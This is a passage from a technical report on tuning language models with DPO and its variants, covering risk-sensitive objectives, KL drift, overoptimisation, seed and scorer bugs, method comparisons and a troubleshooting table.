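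Larger batches reduce variance, but the batch must be twenty times larger for a 5% tail to contain as many samples as training on the mean uses in total. Liu, Wu and colleagues show that the split between prompts and responses also matters. With B prompts and N responses to each, the error terms in their CVaR gradient estimates are of order 1/(BN) + 1/B. More responses per prompt shrink only the first term, so beyond a point, reducing the error further requires more prompts.

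Blindness does not improve with batch size, and can get worse. Consider 16 answers to one prompt, with α = 0.1 and a 25% chance that each answer is wrong. The quantile is the second-lowest reward, so the gradient can be non-zero only if at most one answer is wrong. This happens in about 6% of such groups, because a small sample sometimes estimates the quantile poorly. With 400 answers, the estimate is accurate and the gradient is practically always zero.

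Liu and colleagues replace the batch quantile with a learned threshold, which makes the method easier to analyse. They prove that training converges to a stationary point of the objective, under assumptions that include conditions on its smoothness. A plateau with zero gradient is also a stationary point, so the proof does not rule out blindness. Reusing tail responses for several updates is another way to learn more from them. Tajwar and colleagues found PPO more robust to such reuse than REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, though they did not test risk measures.

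### Measurements of stability

The evidence from language models consists of training curves and scores over a few random seeds. The concentration, switching and starting-point effects of token-level penalties are still predictions. Measuring gradients at individual positions could test them.

The direct evidence that Ra-DPO trains more stably than TDPO2 is the figure that repeats the Pythia 1.4B comparison with three seeds. Zhang and colleagues base their claim of "greater stability" on the figure's shaded bands, which show one standard deviation, and give no numbers for the spread. With three runs per method, a standard test at the 5% level could distinguish the two standard deviations at any one point in training only if one were more than six times the other. The figure is consistent with more stable training but is weak evidence for it.

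The strongest comparison of smooth and abrupt risk measures comes from RVPO, which applies entropic risk to the separate criteria on which a judge scores each response. Montero and colleagues trained each method with five seeds, tested it every 50 steps for 300 steps, and reported the best and last checkpoints. The table gives the average HealthBench scores, with the standard deviation for the last checkpoint.

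| How the method combines criteria | 3B: best → last | 7B: best → last | 14B: best → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (GDPO) | 0.178 → 0.111 ± 0.036 | 0.192 → 0.022 ± 0.026 | 0.207 → 0.042 ± 0.084 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 0.172 → 0.023 ± 0.025 | 0.215 → 0.160 ± 0.035 | 0.222 → 0.153 ± 0.080 |
| Lowest criterion only | 0.180 → 0.136 ± 0.012 | 0.190 → 0.041 ± 0.070 | 0.243 → 0.157 ± 0.077 |
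| Entropic risk (RVPO) | 0.180 → 0.154 ± 0.020 | 0.214 → 0.152 ± 0.040 | 0.254 → 0.217 ± 0.044 |

Every method scored lower late in training than at its best, partly because "best" is the highest of six scores. The average over seeds can hide how severe the failures were. For GDPO at 14B, the mean of 0.042 and standard deviation of 0.084 are exactly what four runs at zero and one at 0.21 would give, so most of its runs may have collapsed.

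Entropic risk retained more of its best score than the pure minimum at all three sizes. The gap in final scores is about three standard errors at 7B but about one and a half at the other two sizes. The 7B result is also somewhat biased, because Montero and colleagues chose the risk coefficient at that size and favoured settings with good final scores. They then used the same settings at 3B and 14B. In the single runs behind that choice, a constant coefficient of 5 peaked higher than a gradual schedule from 0.5 to 2 but was less stable. These results fit the argument for smooth measures and gradual schedules, but a policy that learns to exploit the judge could also produce them. Risk over criteria also involves no rare samples, so any part of the argument that depends on them does not apply here.

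The predicted rise in variance as α shrinks has not appeared in final scores. Liu and colleagues trained RA-RLHF at five levels of α from 0.1 to 0.9, with five seeds each, and measured the average score over the worst 20% of outcomes. The standard deviation of this average was between 0.20 and 0.23 on Safe-RLHF and between 0.25 and 0.28 on IMDb. On the toxicity task, it was smaller at α = 0.1 and 0.3 than at the other three levels.

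These figures can't rule out noisier gradients, because training averages over many steps and a standard deviation from five runs has an error of about a third. Part of the spread probably comes from the evaluation itself, since the untrained base model already had a standard deviation of 0.09 on the same measure on IMDb. The risk levels are also milder than the 0.05 and 0.01 at which Greenberg and colleagues saw CVaR training fail.

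## Setting the coefficients and judging a run

Many published comparisons between DPO and its variants do not show whether the new method was better or had only changed the model less. Anyone tuning a model faces the same problem. A sensible order is to hold constant everything the methods share, start measuring drift at the first step, tune plain DPO, and only then add a penalty, an anchor or a risk measure.

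### Before the first run

Every log-ratio and KL divergence depends on the reference model, so its checkpoint, prompt format and numerical precision must stay the same throughout. The preference pairs should stay fixed too, with some held out for measurement. The prompts used to choose settings must be separate from those used to report final results.

At step zero the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios, the margin and every KL should be zero, and the DPO loss should be log 2, or 0.693. Other values point to a mismatch, such as dropout being active in only one model.

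Precision can also distort later measurements. In the study of capability loss under a supervised anchor, Yuan measured an average margin of about 7 with the 4-bit weights used in training, but about 3 with the unquantised 16-bit base model. A target margin from another paper is of little use if it was measured at a different precision.

Anyone repeating a run with different random seeds also needs to check that the runs differ. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, traced identical scores to a PyTorch default that gave every run the same data order, whatever its seed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K for three seeds, which looked like stability. After the fix, the scores were 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%.

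### What to log

Four sets of measurements cover most failures:

- the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses, logged separately
- the gap between those log-ratios, and the margin, which is β times the gap
- the sequential KL on each response
- the reverse KL on responses that the policy generates itself, with their length

The first two need no extra computation, because DPO already computes them. Averages can hide individual preferred responses whose log-ratios keep falling, so Pipano and colleagues computed the preferred log-ratio of every training pair at several checkpoints.

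Estimating the reverse KL requires sampling. Every few hundred steps, the policy generates answers to a fixed set of prompts, and the estimate is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Some individual log-ratios will be negative. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists an alternative for each sampled token, w − 1 − log w, where w is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. It has the same expected value and is never negative.

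Either estimate works for logging, but neither should go directly into a loss. With the sampled tokens held fixed, the gradient of the plain log-ratio averages to zero, so it applies no penalty. The other estimate approximates the reverse KL, but its gradient is that of the forward KL.

A KL of 0.5 per token adds up to 100 over a 200-token response, and the total can change just because responses get longer. Logging both the per-token and total KL avoids this confusion. If the reverse KL rises while the sequential KL stays flat, the policy is drifting on text that the dataset does not cover.

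### A sweep of plain DPO

A common starting point is β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used it for all their Ra-DPO runs, with the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. A first sweep might use β values of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with several checkpoints in each epoch.

Lowering β does not always increase drift, because β also multiplies the gradient. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the final KL from 0.54 to 0.83 per token, as the usual view of β predicts, but at still smaller values the model barely moved.

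Kruzhilov explains this with a simple stopping rule. Suppose a pair stops contributing once its gradient with respect to the gap Δ between the log-ratios falls below a tolerance τ. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives

Δ = (1/β) log( β/τ − 1 )

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start. The gap is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks for larger values. The tolerance τ in these runs was about 0.0006, so training stalled below β ≈ 0.0012 and drift peaked near 0.0028. These numbers depend on the optimiser and learning rate. AdamW rescales its steps, which hides much of the effect except when β is very small.

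The DPO loss cannot be used to choose β, because it depends only on the product of β and the gap Δ. A gap of 100 at β = 0.01 and a gap of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313. Kruzhilov tested these two values of β on UltraFeedback, adjusting the learning rates to compensate. The validation losses were nearly the same, but the KLs differed by a factor of about 3 and the length-controlled win rates by about 14 points.

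Logging Δ itself solves the problem. Kruzhilov also proposes a rescaled loss,

(1/β) log[ (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 ]

which has the same minimum as DPO for any positive β. In the example with equal DPO losses, its values are −38 and −19, so the difference is visible. It is a change of scale, not a better objective, and Kruzhilov does not claim that it beats a well-tuned DPO run. All the experiments used LoRA on models of 4 billion parameters or fewer.

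### Adding one term at a time

Once plain DPO is well tuned, the next run can add a second term and keep everything else unchanged. If a run adds an anchor and a risk penalty together, nobody can tell which of them produced the result. The table gives starting values from experiments described in this report.

| Coefficient | Starting value | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | Large log-ratios and reverse KL; at extremely low values, no movement | The loss falls quickly but the answers hardly change |
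| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ in Ra-DPO; 10⁻⁶ in Li's runs | All curves stay nearly flat | Log-ratios jump between steps and samples degrade |
| α in TDPO2 or Ra-DPO2 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Curves match those of DPO | Sequential KL stays low and the gap stops growing |
| Risk level μ in Ra-DPO | 0.95 to 0.99 for CVaR; 5 to 9 for entropic risk | Depends on the convention in the code | Depends on the convention in the code |
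| Supervised term | 1 divided by the response length | The preferred response keeps falling | Both responses gain probability |

β trades learning from the pairs against staying near the reference model. The learning rate trades speed against control, and α trades separation of the pair against drift on the dispreferred response. A stronger risk level shifts the penalty from the average token towards the few whose probability has fallen furthest. The supervised term trades a higher probability for the preferred wording against freedom to write something better.

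Logging the weight on each pair also helps when setting α, because a large penalty inside the sigmoid can keep that weight near 1 on pairs that the policy already separates.

### Comparing methods at equal drift

A penalty can lower drift just by slowing training. The invented results below show how this can look like an improvement. Both methods start from the same model, and the win rate is against a fixed opponent.

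| Steps | DPO: reverse KL | DPO: win rate (%) | With penalty: reverse KL | With penalty: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 | 56 | 1 | 51 |
| 500 | 9 | 61 | 2 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 58 | 4 | 54 |
| 2,000 | 25 | 52 | 9 | 57 |

After 2,000 steps, the penalised method scores five points higher than DPO and has drifted much less. At the same KL, however, DPO scores higher, by 56 to 54 at a KL of 4 and by 61 to 57 at a KL of 9. Stopping DPO after 500 steps would give a better model than the penalised run, with the same drift and a quarter of the training. The penalty would have been justified if the penalised model had scored 64 at a KL of 9.

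To match drift, one can compare checkpoints with the same KL or raise β in plain DPO until its final KL matches. These two approaches can produce different models, so the best evidence is a curve of quality against drift, with several values of β and several checkpoints for each training method. The Ra-DPO experiments do not include such a curve.

Drift should be measured by a quantity that none of the compared methods penalises, so reverse KL on the policy's own samples is a fairer common measure than sequential KL. Evaluating a method that targets the tail should also include measuring the tail.

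Comparing methods at equal drift is the right way to test a claim that one of them gains more from a given amount of drift. If drift does no harm in the application, comparing each method's best checkpoint after equal tuning effort is enough. Both comparisons need many prompts to detect small differences. For two independent win rates near 50%, a four-point difference reaches two standard errors only with about 1,250 prompts per method.

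### Overoptimisation in direct alignment

The pattern in the DPO column, where quality rises and then falls as drift grows, comes from experiments on summarising Reddit posts that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error around a target gap, and SLiC's loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. They ran each method at seven values of β and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

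For all three methods, more drift first improved the win rate and then reduced it. With a weak constraint, most 6.9B runs were at their best after a quarter of an epoch, so a comparison of final checkpoints would have missed the best models. The 1B model drifted furthest and overoptimised almost at once. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation, and the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

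They described the curve with a formula from earlier work on RLHF. With d for the square root of the reverse KL, quality follows

R(d) = d( a − b log d )

where a and b are fitted constants. When both are positive, quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump but not this particular equation.

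The same study tested whether a falling preferred log-ratio is a sign of trouble. On held-out pairs, the win rate rose at first as the log-ratio fell, and declined only after the log-ratio had fallen further. This is consistent with benign displacement, and it means that stopping as soon as the preferred response lost probability would have ended these runs too early.

Later methods, such as χPO and SQUAREDPO, have reduced the decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) introduces IS-DPO, which uses importance sampling (reweighting samples from one distribution so that they represent another). A separate reward model judged its summarisation experiments. At β = 0.01, all the earlier methods except χPO still overoptimised after two epochs, while IS-DPO did not and had a much lower KL.

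At β = 0.1 the order of drift reversed, with IS-DPO having a higher KL than the other methods. It also performed better. When methods are compared at the same β, which one drifts more can therefore depend on the value chosen, which is another reason to plot the curve.

### What accuracy and win rates can hide

Pair-ranking accuracy, also called reward accuracy, measures only the sign of the margin, and only on responses that the policy itself may not have generated. In the earlier example of two policies with the same loss, both ranked the pair correctly, although one had made the preferred response less likely. A model could move nearly all its probability to a nonsensical third response and still rank every pair correctly.

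Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate across their DPO and SLiC runs. The two were weakly related in the IPO runs, but only because larger models did better on both. Training loss was no better at predicting win rate. Ranking accuracy is still useful for checking that the model is learning from the preference pairs at all.

Win rates compare generated text, but length can distort them. Suppose two models are equally good, and the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time. If one model writes the longer answer in 80% of the comparisons, it wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of them. Length-controlled win rates are designed to remove this advantage. Plain win rates and average lengths should appear beside them, because the adjustment is an estimate.

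Tightening the KL constraint does not remove the length bias. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the variation in log-ratios when the KL was small and when the model was small. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the curve of win rate against KL, but quality still declined at high KL.

The choice of judge also affects the percentages, so results from different judges are not interchangeable even if the ranking of models stays the same. AlpacaEval 2 normally uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Pipano and colleagues used GPT-4o instead to save money, citing evidence that the ranking is robust to this choice, and Kruzhilov used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding a second judge and also showing the two answers in reverse order helps to detect preferences unrelated to quality.

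Automatic scoring without a judge can also fail. In Yuan's study, extraction accuracy seemed to drop to 61.6% partway through training because the scorer rejected "1" where it expected "Item 1". Accepting equivalent forms raised the figure to 98.8%.

### Twenty variants under one protocol

Li compared plain DPO with 19 other methods in a shared codebase, and Yuan cites the comparison as evidence that no variant outperforms DPO. Li used each method to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times on pairs built from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and published defaults for the other settings. Li then tested each method against DPO with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.26%. The table shows some of the results.

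| Method | Accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 ± 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62 ± 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 ± 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 ± 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| KTO | 50.48 ± 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 ± 2.27 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.23 ± 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

No method significantly beat DPO, and SimPO, which uses no reference model, was significantly worse. A lack of significance does not show that the methods are equal. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. But with five runs per method, a standard deviation of about 2 points and the corrected significance threshold, a difference would need to be about 7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. ORPO's 4-point lead was therefore too small for the test to confirm reliably.

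The top two methods both help keep the preferred response probable, ORPO through a supervised term and DPO-Positive through a penalty. This fits the evidence that anchors help on mathematics, but the comparison cannot confirm it. The comparison did not include TDPO or Ra-DPO.

Twelve of the 20 methods had exactly the same final loss for all five seeds, probably because of the data-order bug, yet every method's reported accuracy varied between seeds, so it is unclear how independent the five runs were. Using default settings reflects common practice but may penalise methods whose defaults came from other tasks. The methods also trained for the same number of steps rather than to the same amount of drift.

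In a smaller comparison of models up to 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from worst to best, scoring 85.82% at 7B against 83.85% for DPO. A more flexible rule for finding the final number in each answer reversed that order, with DPO at 84.99% and SimPO at 80.97%. Li attributes the change in ranking across model sizes to scale and partly to formatting, but the reversal suggests that formatting accounts for SimPO's whole lead over DPO at 7B.

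The study is good evidence that swapping one loss for another without tuning is unlikely to produce a large gain. It does not rule out gains of a few points, and it covers only one model family and mostly one kind of problem.

### Fresh samples and a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset becomes less representative of the policy's responses as training goes on. If the policy starts to favour a bad answer that no pair contains, nothing in the data corrects it. Sampling new responses from the current policy and labelling them provides feedback on the responses it is now likely to produce.

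Li compared DPO with SGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates four fresh answers per problem. At 1.5B parameters, SGRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%, but SGRPO took 2.8 GPU-hours instead of 0.33. At 0.5B, SGRPO scored slightly lower than DPO, 32.5% against 34.0%, and used almost 90 times the compute. A weaker model may generate too few correct answers to learn from.

These results do not isolate the effect of fresh data, because SGRPO also has a different loss. A cleaner test would be to run DPO twice with the same number of labels, once on fixed pairs and once on pairs renewed during training. The advantage on GSM8K did not carry over to the harder MATH problems, on which the two methods scored 26.6% and 26.5%. Fresh pairs can still do harm if the two responses in a pair are very similar, as in the refusal experiments.

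### Moving the reference model

When training runs in rounds, each round can either keep the original reference model or start from the latest policy as its reference. Resetting the reference hides accumulated drift. If a response gains a log-ratio of 2 in each of five rounds, the change in each round looks modest, but the response ends up about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the original model.

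Zhang and Ba move the reference model gradually. After each step its weights become

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

where η is slightly below 1. This is an exponential moving average, or EMA. With η = 0.99, the reference model follows the policy with a memory of about 100 steps.

Their equations show that with a moving reference model, the constraint limits how fast the policy moves but not how far. Suppose the reward pushes a single parameter in one direction with constant force, and let r be the learning rate times β times the sensitivity of the model's output to that parameter. If the reference model is fixed, the penalty grows until it balances the push and the parameter stops. If the reference model moves, the parameter keeps moving at a fraction (1 − η)/(1 − η + r) of its unpenalised speed, which is one half for η = 0.99 and r = 0.01.

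The approximation also implies that training is stable only if r stays below 1 + η in every direction. When r is above η, the gap between the two models oscillates. A large β can therefore destabilise the training it is meant to restrain.

The method improved on GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the OlympiadBench mathematics problems rose from 50.8% to 53.9%, and the HotpotQA score of a 3-billion-parameter model that uses a search engine to answer questions rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. These gains come from the moving reference together with a more precise KL estimate, which is exact for the most likely tokens and sampled for the rest.

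The results do not transfer directly to DPO. Zhang and Ba name TR-DPO as an earlier method that moves the reference model in preference alignment. DPO measures its margin relative to the reference model, so the margin shrinks as the reference moves toward the trained model, and pairs that had almost stopped contributing to the gradient contribute again. With a moving reference, it is worth keeping a copy of the original model and logging the KL against both.

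### Whether to keep the KL penalty

Recent studies differ on whether to keep the penalty. Li set it to zero in all the GRPO-type runs, including the best one at 1.5B. Another of these runs, CISPO, fell to 5.2%, but most of its updates hit a separate limit on step size, and there is no comparable run with a penalty to show whether one would have helped. Zhang and Ba keep the penalty and apply it at each token. They found that a penalty on the whole response did not help with long reasoning, because it also penalises each token for all the drift that follows it.

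There is less reason to penalise drift from the reference model when a program checks the final answer, because such a program leaves fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model does. The penalty may still protect other abilities, but dropping it removes the need to run the reference model. These reinforcement-learning experiments used models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, and they do not show what large laboratories do with their main models.

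The case for keeping the reference model is stronger for DPO on a fixed dataset, because no new samples correct the policy when it drifts. When training with checkable rewards, a run without the KL penalty is a reasonable comparison. That run should still log the KL, which needs the reference model only for occasional evaluations.

### Symptoms and first remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
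|---|---|---|
| All curves stay flat and the loss stays near 0.693 | Steps are too small, perhaps because β is tiny | Raise the learning rate, or raise β if it is far below 0.01 |
| The preferred log-ratio falls and samples get worse | Harmful displacement | Remove pairs with very similar responses, then try an anchor |
| The preferred log-ratio falls and samples improve | Benign displacement | Continue, and keep checking samples |
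| Reverse KL rises while the win rate falls | Overoptimisation | Use an earlier checkpoint, then try a larger β |
| Reverse KL rises but sequential KL does not | Drift in text outside the dataset | Label fresh samples from the policy |
| A new penalty lowers both drift and quality | Slower learning | Compare at equal reverse KL, then lower α |
| Both log-ratios rise together | The supervised term is too strong | Lower its coefficient |
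| Well-separated pairs keep a weight near 1 | The token-level penalty dominates the margin | Lower α or use a milder risk level |
| The win rate rises only without length control | Longer answers | Balance the lengths within pairs |
| A benchmark score collapses but the answers look right | The scorer rejects a new format | Read the outputs and accept equivalent forms |
| Different seeds give identical results | The data order never changes | Pass the seed to the data sampler |
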